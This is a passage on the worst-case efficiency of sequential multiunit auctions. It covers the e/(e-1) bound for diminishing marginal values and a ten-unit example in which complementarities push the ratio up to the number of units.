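Ahunbay and Vetta used linear programming to prove that the ratio never exceeds e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if each extra unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. The worst-case ratio approaches this limit as the number of units grows. *Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions with No Overbidding* (2020) had already established the same limit for buyers who never bid more than the next unit is worth to them. That assumption is mild for a single sale, but in a series it excludes some sensible play, because looking ahead can make it rational to bid more.

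If extra units can be worth more than earlier ones, the highest ratio equals the number of units. Suppose A needs all ten units for a project worth 1, while B wants a single unit worth slightly more than 1/10. A would have to outbid B ten times and pay more than 1 in total, so A gives up at the start. B takes one unit, the other nine are useless, and the ratio is almost 10. If the seller offered the ten units as a single lot and both buyers bid their values, A would win and pay B's value for one unit.
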